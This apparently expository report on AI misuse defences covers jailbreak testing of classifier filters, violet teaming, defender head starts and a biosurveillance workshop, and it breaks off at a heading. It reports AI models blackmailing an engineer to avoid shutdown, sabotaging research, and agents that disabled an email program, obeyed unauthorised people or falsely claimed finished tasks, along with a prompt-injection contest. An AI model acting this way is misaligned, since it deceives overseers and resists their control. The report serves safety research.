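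If the older filters still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the final version would add less than 1%. The new design also reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older design to 0.05%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger.

It is less certain that the final version is harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 they would have found at the older design's rate. If the two designs were equally strong, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the rewards between rounds, as well as the model behind the filters. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one in the previous version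 either, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

An attack that gets through can still make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Neither attack used the newer kind of disguise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

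### What a filter costs its users

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. These rates are close to those that Sharma and colleagues measured.

- Harmful conversations stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
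- Innocent conversations blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.004 = 39,996, or about 40,000

The filter blocks about 42 innocent conversations for every harmful one, so the provider would be wrong to treat everyone whose conversation is blocked as a suspect. If the filter blocked only 0.05% of innocent conversations and still caught 95% of harmful ones, the number of innocent conversations blocked would fall to about 5,000.

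Whether 40,000 refusals are justified depends on what the 950 people wanted. Most providers would accept that many refusals to keep instructions for a nerve agent from those people, but probably not to stop 950 rude poems. Sharma and colleagues also found that mistaken refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists would be affected more than other users.

The remaining 50 harmful conversations get through, and people whom the filter stops can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. On the same assumption, each attempt would have only about a 6.7% chance of success. A filter that stops 93% of attempts may do little against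 an attacker who keeps trying, unless the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

### Whether training carries over to other situations

Training can improve a test score without changing much else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional dilemma to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

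The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test almost solved the problem there, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

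Broader training generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice but never has to act, which makes them quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of the audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

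Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they don't regard a score of zero as a guarantee. Their audit also covers a limited set of failures, all of which Anthropic chose.

In a later experiment, Anthropic had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and scored the repairs partly on tests that the agents had not seen. It measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each repair closed, so a rise from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as 75%. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on the unseen tests. Anthropic also measured general abilities and rejected any method that reduced them. It did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a provider that keeps training a model after repairing it would need to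 repeat the tests.

### The same harm with another model

These studies show lower failure rates for particular harms in particular products. They do not measure how many people were spared harm, because no one tracked what users did after a filter or refusal stopped them. If 800 of the 950 people in the filter example then got the same help from another company's model, the filter would still score 95% but would have prevented at most 150 harmful acts.

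## The argument for violet teaming and how it differs from red teaming

If one AI product stops an attacker, the attacker can switch to another, so violet teaming aims to strengthen the institutions that AI endangers, such as banks, mail services and laboratories, against attacks using any model. Aviv Ovadya proposed the idea in 2023, and within months Alexander Titus was using the term more broadly.

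### Ovadya's proposal

Ovadya, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was on the red team that tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. He set out his idea of violet teaming in a WIRED essay, *Red Teaming Improved GPT-4. Violet Teaming Goes Even Further*, and explained it in a Marketplace radio interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

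As the essay's title suggests, Ovadya thought the red teaming had been useful, but he objected that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system being tested. If a tester gets GPT-4 to explain how to build a weapon, OpenAI has a flaw to fix. But GPT-4's new abilities could also damage public institutions and shared goods such as trust, which OpenAI doesn't control and cannot repair. For example, people used to have some reason to believe that a fluent message full of personal details came from someone who knew them. No change to GPT-4 would restore that reason once other models could write such messages too.

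Many people were calling for companies to slow down. Ovadya told Marketplace that companies lacked the economic incentives to do so, and that society therefore had to become more resilient as fast as it could.

*Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation* (Titus, 2023) quotes his definition from the essay, in which a violet team first works out what an AI system could damage in society and then helps others use that system to build defences. The team plays a supporting role because a bank, for example, knows far more about fraud than an AI company does. The same system is useful for defence because a model that can write a convincing scam in any style has also learned a good deal about what scams look like.

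To put this into practice, Ovadya proposed a "resilience incubator", though he reported no trial of one. It would pair people who know an institution well with developers who can quickly build products on the unreleased model. His example was targeted scams and disinformation, which AI companies struggle to prevent. In the interview he described tools that read large amounts of text to detect whether someone is using AI for fraud or manipulation. He wanted as much of this work as possible to happen before release.

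### The wider sense

Titus came to the subject from biology, having been the first head of biotechnology at the US Department of Defense. In July 2023 he published a preprint, *Violet Teaming AI in the Life Sciences*, about AI tools that help engineer living things. These tools may speed up work on medicines and crops, but they may also help someone create a new pathogen. He called for research on the risks alongside research on the opportunities, so that society could reduce the risks without giving up the opportunities.

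A month later, Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, credited Ovadya with the idea and broadened it to bring social and ethical questions into the design of a technology. They call this approach "sociotechnical" because it studies how a technology and the people around it shape each other. Testers can question a model to find out whether it gives dangerous information, but to find out what people will do with that information, they may have to study how a laboratory works or how a whole population behaves. In their view, this work is never finished because people keep finding new uses for a system.

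The main example is a model that designs DNA or protein sequences. It would check each sequence for hazards while generating it, instead of leaving that to someone else afterwards. Developers could also train the model to avoid features linked to virulence or easy transmission. They would then compare it with an unrestricted version to see whether it was less useful to an attacker but still reliable for ordinary protein engineering.

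In *Written statement*, addressed to a US Senate forum that December, Titus (2023) put more weight on who takes part. He complained that AI developers and biosecurity specialists dominated the discussion of catastrophic risk, and wanted economists, ethicists, healthcare providers, lawyers and social scientists to join them. An economist, for example, could estimate how much a restriction would reduce the development of new treatments. Titus also kept Ovadya's idea of using the worrying technology for defence, and suggested that AI might help scientists respond quickly to a new pathogen.

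Titus and Russell count building a hazard check into the sequence-designing model as violet teaming, but in Ovadya's sense it is an ordinary mitigation, because it restrains only that model's users. Someone with an unrestricted model could still design a dangerous sequence and order the DNA. A violet team in Ovadya's sense would give the unreleased model to the companies that make DNA to order, so that they could learn to recognise dangerous designs from any source.

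The later Paraphrase Project came close to this. According to Microsoft, a team from several sectors showed that AI could help design candidate toxic proteins that passed existing screening systems, and the work led to stronger screening. Because the screening is separate from the design tools, it also applies to orders from people who use other tools.

### The four colours compared

| | Object of study | Output | Participants | Sign of success |
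|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | The product, as an attacker or a vulnerable user would meet it | Failures, with the steps to reproduce them | Internal and outside testers | They find serious weaknesses before anyone else does |
| Blue | The product's defences | Filters, monitoring, repairs and responses to incidents | The provider's engineers and security staff | Attacks fail, or staff catch them early |
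| Purple | Attacks and defences together | Repairs that attackers and defenders have retested jointly | The red and blue teams | A repair holds when the red team changes its attack |
| Violet, Ovadya's sense | An institution or public good that the product could harm | Defensive tools built with the same model | The provider, people from the institution and tool developers | The institution withstands attacks made with any model |
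| Violet, Titus and Russell's sense | The technology and the people who use it or live with it | Designs, safeguards and policies that weigh benefits against risks | Red and blue teams, with experts on ethics, society, economics and policy | The technology delivers its benefits at a lower risk |

Titus's slides describe traditional red, blue and purple teams as being only about the technology. This is slightly overstated, since Microsoft's red team role-plays people in distress and starts from harms in the world. But even when a red team considers people, its findings normally lead to changes in the product. Ovadya's violet team also tries to change what happens to people who never use the product.

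### One scam, four responses

A fraudster might ask an email assistant to imitate a colleague and request an urgent payment. A red team tries this before release, gets a convincing draft, and records the prompts that worked.

A blue team then builds defences into the product. It might add a filter for such drafts and an alert for any account that produces hundreds of similar payment requests.

In purple teaming, the two teams work together. The attackers rewrite the demand as a friendly reminder, which the filter misses. The defenders adjust the filter, and the attackers try again. They also check that genuine invoices still get through.

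A violet team in Ovadya's sense would bring in a bank and a consumer-protection body. The provider would let them use the unreleased model on its servers. They would have it write thousands of scam messages in languages and styles familiar to the bank's customers, mix these with genuine messages, and train a detector to tell them apart. The bank could use the detector to warn customers and delay suspicious payments, and the consumer body could offer it to anyone who wants to check a message. Before relying on the detector, they should test it on scams written with other models, because a detector that recognises only one model's style would soon be useless.

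An example with invented numbers shows the possible gain. Suppose the bank's customers receive 1,000 scam messages a month, 300 written with the assistant and 700 with other tools. A product filter that blocks 95% of the assistant's share stops 285 messages, but if every blocked fraudster switches to another tool, it prevents none. A detector that catches 60% of all scam messages catches 600, whichever tools the fraudsters use.

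The detector also has drawbacks. It needs access to private messages, and its false alarms will delay legitimate payments. If it is public, fraudsters can test messages against it until one passes.

### The argument in steps

The case for violet teaming in Ovadya's sense rests on three premises:

1. Providers cannot train some harms out of a model, because the harmful use and the honest use depend on the same ability.
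2. Rival models will soon have that ability, so one provider cannot prevent the harm by holding back its own.
3. Defenders need time to prepare, and access to the model helps them.

If all three hold, a provider that wants to reduce harm should help defenders before it releases the model.

The email assistant has an ability with both honest and harmful uses. A draft that asks a colleague to pay an invoice today may be fraudulent or genuine, and the text alone often doesn't show which. Knowledge of viruses is just as hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Some developers also release models without any safeguards, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. The premise is weaker for requests that have hardly any honest purpose, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because filters can refuse those with little effect on other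 users.

There is good evidence that rivals catch up. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Helen Toner's April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains that few organisations can afford to build the most advanced model at any time, but the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often be done on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. A policy meant to keep terrorists from a particular dangerous ability therefore has to control more and more people over time.

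Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, shorten the gap. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. A similar score on one test doesn't prove that the two models would give an attacker equal help. Still, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release or monitor how people use it.

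Defenders usually need more time than attackers because they have more to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps each side takes when there is a flaw in ordinary software. An attacker has to find the flaw, write a program that exploits it, and attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out, and wait for users to install it. Defenders can't skip the testing, because a bad repair may do more damage than the flaw. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

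The claim that rivals will soon catch up is in tension with the claim that defenders need time. If rivals were years away, a provider could withhold the model, but if they were only days away, defenders could not finish in time. The argument works best when an ability will spread whatever one provider does, but slowly enough for defenders to act first. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and admits that it may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive at once.

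Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines that are more capable than their makers and act against them. Having a scam detector does not justify releasing a model that its developers may not be able to control.

### How much a head start helps

A simple formula relates a head start to the danger that remains:

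exposure = max(0, D − H)

D is the time defenders need to find, fix and install a defence. H is their head start, the time between when they get the model and when attackers can use a similar one. The maximum keeps exposure from being negative.

Suppose defenders need 30 days to find the weaknesses, 50 to build and test a defence, and 70 to install it, so D = 150 days. A head start of 90 days would cut the time they are exposed from 150 days to 60. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out how often attackers strike and how much damage each attack does.

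The head start can end before the provider's release date. If a rival releases a similar model after 40 days, H is 40 and exposure rises to 110 days, even if the provider keeps its promise to wait for 90. D also differs between organizations, so a single value would be misleading. A large bank that needs 80 days would be ready in time, while a hospital that needs 300 days would be exposed for 210.

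The idea of a fixed head start comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits 90 days, sometimes 30 more, before publishing it. Landolt and colleagues think AI weakens this arrangement, because attackers with a capable model can find the same flaw. They propose instead that the model's provider give defenders a head start with it.

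To study this, they built a game between a provider, attackers and defenders. The provider decides when each side gets a new model. Every week, attackers and defenders each try to complete their next step on one flaw, and their chance of success depends on the model they have. A released repair takes nine weeks to reach all users, which matches an industry average of about 63 days.

Better models did not help defenders much when both sides received each new model together. From GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' overall result barely changed. Faster repairs helped little because attackers also got faster and users were still slow to install them. Withholding a model from everybody didn't help either, since both sides kept the old one. Giving Mythos to defenders first reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34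 to 0.27. The best head start was about 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks with two.

The finding that some head start is best is more reliable than the number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, playing five kinds of security expert, estimate how good each AI model was at each step. They also had to choose how heavily to weigh the drawbacks of delay. When they varied the estimates of ability, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But in their game, attackers get the new ability only when this provider releases it, which leaves out the rivals who make the head start urgent.

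Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds them. In this model, defenders complete their protection at a random time, at an average rate of μ per year. Attackers obtain an adequate substitute from elsewhere at a rate of λ per year. If the provider releases its model after τ years, the chance that a given defence is ready before both events is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

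In Commey's illustrative example, defenders take an average of 146 days to be ready (a rate of 2.5 a year), and attackers take an average of just over a year to find a substitute for the model (a rate of 0.95 a year). A 90-day head start then gives defenders a 42% chance of being ready in time, and 180 days gives them 59%. Even if the provider never released the model, their chance would be only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. In a less favourable case, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then gives defenders only an 11% chance, and a longer one would hardly help. Announcing a long head start therefore shows little unless the provider also reports how fast defenders are installing their protection.

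### Differential access and societal adaptation

Related work covers who should get early access to a model and what else defenders can do. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) return to "differential access", a term they coined in a 2025 report on cybersecurity. It means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain as much advantage as possible over attackers.

Access becomes stricter as a model becomes more dangerous. For low-risk abilities, a provider promotes access and may publish the model openly. For riskier ones, it manages access by checking who its users are and limiting what each can do. For the most dangerous, it denies access by default and admits only a few defenders. When choosing them, it considers how safely they can handle the model and how much other people depend on them.

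One of the 2025 report's suggestions was a small, trusted group of organisations whose software much of the world relies on, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave early access to such a group.

Differential access overlaps with violet teaming, but a company that receives a model early may use it only to repair its own software, whereas Ovadya wanted tools that protect a public good. His proposal also covers harms such as manipulation, for which there may be no software to repair.

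Bernardi and colleagues take a broader view. They use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. Their framework follows a harm from the use of AI, through its first success, to the wider damage, and looks for a way to intervene at each point. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people in order to get into a company's computers:

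- The company can help to avoid the attack by making the names and contact details of its staff harder to find.
- It can defend itself by training staff, installing warnings, and requiring a colleague's approval before anybody opens sensitive files.
- It can limit the damage by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot be sure what is true.

None of these measures requires an advanced model. For the payment scam, a rule that staff must telephone before paying into a new account might prevent more fraud than a detector, and it would be quicker to introduce. A violet team that looks only for tools built with the model could miss such a rule. Ovadya's definition therefore seems too narrow, though building tools with the model is still worthwhile when there are too many messages for people to check.

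Information can also help people prepare, even without access to the model. Toner notes that society gains time to adapt if somebody can clearly forecast a dangerous ability before it arrives. For example, if a provider told banks in January what a model due in June would be able to do, they would have five months to change their procedures.

### Objections and replies

Giving defenders early access to a model can lead to leaks. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving copies of it to researchers on request. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers, watching how defenders use it, and closing accounts that behave suspiciously. These measures are less effective at protecting what people learn from the model. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance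 of at least one leak would be 39%. With five organisations it would be 5%, but far fewer people would benefit.

Defences can also reveal flaws to attackers. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues include this risk in their game and still find that a head start helps.

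A more political objection is that private companies end up choosing whom to protect. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, water companies and ports often have weaker security, but they were not among the first to get access. Everyone else outside the chosen group also has to wait. Commey shows why restricting a model can backfire. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, the restriction mostly holds back the defenders. In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equivalent model and loses nothing, though the restriction may still keep the model from less capable criminals.

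Providers can answer part of this objection by choosing defenders who protect many others. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with security firms and cloud companies that already serve large numbers of customers, and with services whose failure would do the most damage. But somebody still has to choose, and Ovadya trusted neither companies nor unrestricted access. He proposed that a representative sample of the people affected meet, learn about the technology, and decide what limits to set. Meta had tried small assemblies of this kind in five countries to consider what Facebook should do about climate misinformation. Such an assembly would have to set its rules before a model was ready, because deliberating afterwards would use up the defenders' head start.

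Many defenders could do little with a model even if they had access to one. A hospital, for example, needs staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that must keep running. In the formula, early access increases H, but a hospital without engineers may have a D so large that the increase hardly matters. Landolt and colleagues' results support this concern, because how quickly defenders could write and test repairs affected the outcome more than any of the attackers' abilities did.

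Ee and Kraprayoon accept this objection and conclude that access is only a first step. They want governments to pay for turning models into finished tools and to send engineers to help install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair security flaws in hospitals. This answer is convincing where somebody provides the money, but a provider that offers only free use of its model has not met the objection.

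A company might also use violet teaming to excuse a risky release. It could run a small programme with a few banks, announce that society is prepared, and release a model it should have held back. It has a reason to do this, because delay costs the company money while other people bear much of the harm from a release. Landolt and colleagues warn that a provider may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

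The reply is that help for defenders should add to the ordinary conditions for release, not replace them. Landolt and colleagues consider only models that have already passed a provider's safety threshold. A provider could go further and tie its release date to results instead of a number of days. For example, it could wait until a certain share of customers have banks that have installed the detector. It would then have a reason to help defenders who are slow to prepare. But it could abandon the condition if a rival released first, so the commitment would be stronger if a regulator or contract enforced it.

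Critics of early access can also object that a full release would protect more people. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages changed a good deal when Commey widened the range of assumptions, and they are not probabilities. The results suggest that whether a head start is the best policy depends on how fast defenders work, how many take part, and how much harm casual misusers would do.

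Violet teaming in Titus and Russell's sense may be too broad to test. They count a defence-research programme on deceptive inputs as an example, and they find violet teaming's aims in European regulation and its philosophy in the work of groups that study threats to democracy. If so many activities qualify, it is hard to say what would count as a company failing at violet teaming, or what evidence would show that it doesn't work.

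Ovadya's sense of violet teaming is easier to test. Researchers could give some banks early access to an AI product and others none, then compare how much each group's customers lose to fraud after release. Measuring an effect on trust in general would be much harder.

Supporters of the wider sense can answer by testing particular versions of it. Titus and Russell propose comparing their sequence-designing model with an unrestricted one. Titus also asked the Senate forum for baselines, such as how much of a model's dangerous biological advice is already on the internet. Without them, nobody can tell whether a safeguard has lowered the risk. *Violet Teaming in Practice* describes a first trial of the wider sense, a workshop that Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) ran with experts on disease surveillance. The organisers say that more evidence is needed.

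## A workshop trial of violet teaming

Batalis and colleagues published their account of the workshop in November 2026. They knew of no earlier attempt to put violet teaming into practice, and they used the term in Titus and Russell's wider sense. Most of them work at research centres at Georgetown University and Texas A&M University, and the US National Science Foundation funded the project.

The workshop was about pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance. These programmes continuously check samples from people and the environment for any organism that might cause disease, not just those on a fixed list. They could help a country notice a new epidemic early, and AI could help interpret the samples. But some analysts fear that AI tools for biology could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

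### One capability, three roles

The organisers put the experts into groups of four or five and tried to include in each a biosurveillance researcher, a technical specialist such as a virologist or bioinformatician, someone who had run or advised government programmes, and a security specialist. In the first session, each group proposed an AI capability that did not yet exist but seemed technically realistic. The groups examined the same capability in the other two sessions, taking a new role each time.

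| Session | Assigned role | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Advisers to the US Department of Defense | Choose the AI capabilities that would most improve biosurveillance |
| Misuse | A well-funded group planning a biological attack | Decide whether the capability would help enough to be worth acquiring |
| Implementation | Managers of a government programme | Bring the capability into use, reduce the risks of misuse, and find practical and legal obstacles |

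In each session, the groups reviewed the scenario, discussed it for about an hour and then took part in a short debrief. Members of the organising committee moderated the groups and took notes.

In the misuse task, the imaginary attackers had to explain how the capability would improve their plan, not just list things that could go wrong. This required them to compare it with simpler methods they could already use.

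### What the groups concluded

The groups found the capability of little use for making a weapon, because it would have made the attackers' work slower and more complicated than the alternatives. They worried more about attacks on the surveillance system itself. Someone could corrupt its data or break into its computers to produce a stream of false alarms, which might distract officials from a real attack or lead them to stop trusting the system.

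One group considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this less likely but could not rule it out, so the group proposed that staff telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. This remedy is inexpensive and works even after a break-in, unless the intruder also controls the call. Engineers who look only for changes to the software could easily miss this remedy.

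The policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group changed the proposal. A tool cannot protect anyone if no agency may lawfully operate it, however well it performs in tests. The experts also raised limits on data sharing, rules on classified information and unstable funding.

These conclusions apply only to the capability and scenario the groups discussed. Batalis and colleagues leave out detailed technical recommendations, so outside specialists cannot check whether the groups were right to dismiss the danger of a weapon. An expert panel can also be wrong about what a determined attacker would find useful, and nobody could test the groups' judgement because the capability was imaginary.

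### Why the order of the sessions may have helped

Batalis and colleagues think the order of the sessions made people more candid. The organisers described all three sessions at the start, so participants knew during the misuse session that they would later have a chance to fix whatever they found. Without that assurance, an expert who wants better disease surveillance might hesitate to describe its weaknesses for fear that someone will use them to justify cancelling it.

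Starting with the benefits also gave the groups a reason to look for fixes. Because the same people worked on the same capability throughout, they could go back and change it. Batalis and colleagues report several cases in which a later session led a group to revise or reprioritise its earlier ideas. Three separate panels would have produced three lists, with nobody responsible for reconciling them.

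However, the same sequence could make a group too forgiving. People who have spent an hour arguing for a capability may not want to abandon it, and the final session covered how to introduce it, not whether to. Batalis and colleagues recommend the method mainly for technologies that are in clear demand despite their risks or that someone will probably deploy anyway. A company preparing a release has a commercial reason to believe that its product fits this description.

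Assigned roles and fixed constraints kept the workshop groups from arguing over endless "what if" questions. In the misuse session, the organisers had left some details open. Groups lost time deciding what to discuss, but they also produced their most original ideas. Some conversations drifted because participants lacked a shared background, so Batalis and colleagues suggest an introductory session or better reading material.

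### How strong the evidence is

The trial was a single workshop with no comparison group. Batalis and colleagues wanted to collect a wide range of ideas and did not try to measure the method's performance. They don't say how many people or groups took part, how many risks the groups found, or how many of those risks another method would have found. The people who designed and moderated the workshop also judged its results and described them as high-quality. Titus, who had promoted violet teaming since 2023, advised them on the design. Their observations may still be accurate, but an independent observer might have noticed more problems.

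It is also unclear whether the results came from violet teaming or just from bringing together the right people. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) describes a two-day workshop held by the research institute RAND and the organisation Helena in January 2026. Small teams drawn from 22 participants, including AI researchers, biosecurity experts and ethicists, looked for ways to reduce the biological risks of AI. They too proposed policy and operational measures alongside technical ones, and considered how each might fail. The organisers did not call this violet teaming. Mixed groups of experts may therefore think of remedies like the telephone call without playing three roles in sequence.

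Repeating the exercise would help show which conclusions depend on who attended. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. If most of ten groups identify the same weakness, the organisers can be fairly confident that other experts would too. Batalis and colleagues cannot know whether a second group would have thought of false alarms.

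The workshop also put only part of violet teaming into practice. Titus and Russell suggested that the US health department convene violet teams to stress-test systems as well as model their risks. The workshop's participants discussed an imaginary system rather than attacking a working one, and they did not build a defensive tool, which violet teaming in Ovadya's sense requires. Batalis and colleagues regard the method as an addition to red teaming and benchmark tests, not a replacement.

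Finally, the subject was a government programme, not a commercial product, and the participants faced no launch deadline or competitors. In a company, an employee who describes a serious misuse may delay a colleague's project, and so may not speak freely even knowing that a session on repairs will follow.

### A version for the email assistant

Batalis and colleagues advise choosing a technology that is advanced enough for a realistic discussion but still open to change. A good time to hold the workshop on the email assistant would be when a prototype can send messages but the company hasn't decided whether customers must approve each one. The workshop could then focus on one proposed feature that lets the assistant answer routine mail without asking the customer.

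Each group might include an office manager who would use the feature, an engineer, a bank employee who handles payments, and a fraud investigator. The company should also invite someone to speak for the people who receive the messages, since they are not its customers.

In the first session, the group would act as a committee of customers and choose which messages are worth answering automatically. The group might pick questions about appointments and deliveries.

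In the second, it would play fraudsters deciding whether the feature is better than the tools they already have. The feature may not help them much with writing scams. But they could trick an assistant that replies from a real employee's account into confirming a false change of bank details, and the colleague who receives the confirmation would have good reason to believe it.

The second session should also consider harm that occurs without an attacker, which the original workshop's misuse session did not cover. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that a sent email is hard to take back and that an assistant with one user often writes to several audiences. A home address belongs in a delivery form but not in a group conversation about a friend's birthday dinner. The group could look for messages in which the assistant might include information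 meant for a different audience.

In the third session, the group would play the company's release team and a bank that wants to use the product. For each risk, the group would name a fix, the person responsible for it and a test of whether it works. For example, the assistant might answer only known senders and leave anything about payments to the customer. Unlike the groups in the original workshop, this one should have explicit permission to recommend dropping the feature.

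The company could then test the group's conclusions on the prototype. Its red team should try the attacks that the group dismissed as well as those it feared, because otherwise no one would notice if the group had wrongly dismissed one.

The red team would also find failures that are hard to predict in a discussion. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had their own email accounts. Some agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who had no authority over them. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email program to protect a secret. Others reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Workshop participants can propose a rule that the assistant must delete confidential messages on request, but only a test will reveal that the assistant says it has deleted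 them when it has not.

### What a controlled comparison would measure

Researchers would have to define "ordinary" red teaming before testing whether the workshop adds anything to it, since Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine more than the model. If the red team is only allowed to type prompts, the workshop will almost certainly find more organisational problems, and researchers will learn little about good red teaming.

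A fair experiment would give every group the same product and the same number of hours, and would assign people at random where possible. It would need three conditions:

- Security testers carry out a normal red-team exercise.
- Mixed groups of experts receive the same red-teaming instructions.
- Mixed groups of experts go through the three violet-teaming sessions.

If both kinds of mixed group did equally well and both beat the security testers, the benefit would come from the choice of people. If the violet-teaming groups did better than the other mixed groups, some of the benefit would come from the sessions themselves.

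The main result should be the number of separate, confirmed harms that each method finds and the others miss. Suppose red teaming finds 30 harms, the workshop finds 20, and 6 appear on both lists. A company that added the workshop to its red teaming would learn of 14 more harms, even though the workshop found fewer overall. To measure what each group misses, researchers could also plant known weaknesses, some in the software and some in the customer's procedures, and record how many each group finds.

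Counting is easiest when the organisers define the harm in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant then sent the exact message the organisers had specified. Software could check all three conditions. But participants scored nothing for thinking of a different harm, and finding harms the organisers have not specified is the main reason to hold a workshop.

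For open-ended findings, the researchers would need judges who don't know which method produced each finding. Even trained judges will be unsure of some cases. In the pilot of its programme for assessing AI risks and impacts, NIST (2025) had people review conversations with AI applications. The reviewers could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of their 741 answers to that question.

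The same pilot shows why one product would not be enough, since a method that finds the most problems in one product may find the fewest in another. NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with red teams and in normal use, and scored the risk each time from 0 to 10. In its example results, a meal planner scored 6.3 with fixed prompts, 3.4 with red teaming and 2.8 in normal use. For an application that discusses television series without giving away the plot, the order was reversed, with scores of 2.3, 3.6 and 4.3.

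Different organisers should also run the comparison separately. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes did this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They agreed on the main features of the agents and the criteria for judging them, but each built its own test environment to see whether the difference affected the findings.

More findings do not necessarily mean less harm, so the researchers would also have to check which repairs the company made and whether they worked. To measure harm, the company could give some customers a version with repairs from red teaming alone, and others a version that also had the workshop's repairs. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 customers would lose money to fraud during the trial with the first version, and 7 with the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company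 would need about 148,000 customers in each group. It would need more if it assigned versions to whole firms instead of individuals, because colleagues tend to receive the same scams.

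## Measured effects of giving defenders early access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations an AI model that could find flaws in their software, and withheld it from the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, came close to the comparison needed to test violet teaming, because only some companies had the model and software flaws can be counted from public records. Those records show a large gain for big technology companies and a much smaller one for the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

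### Project Glasswing

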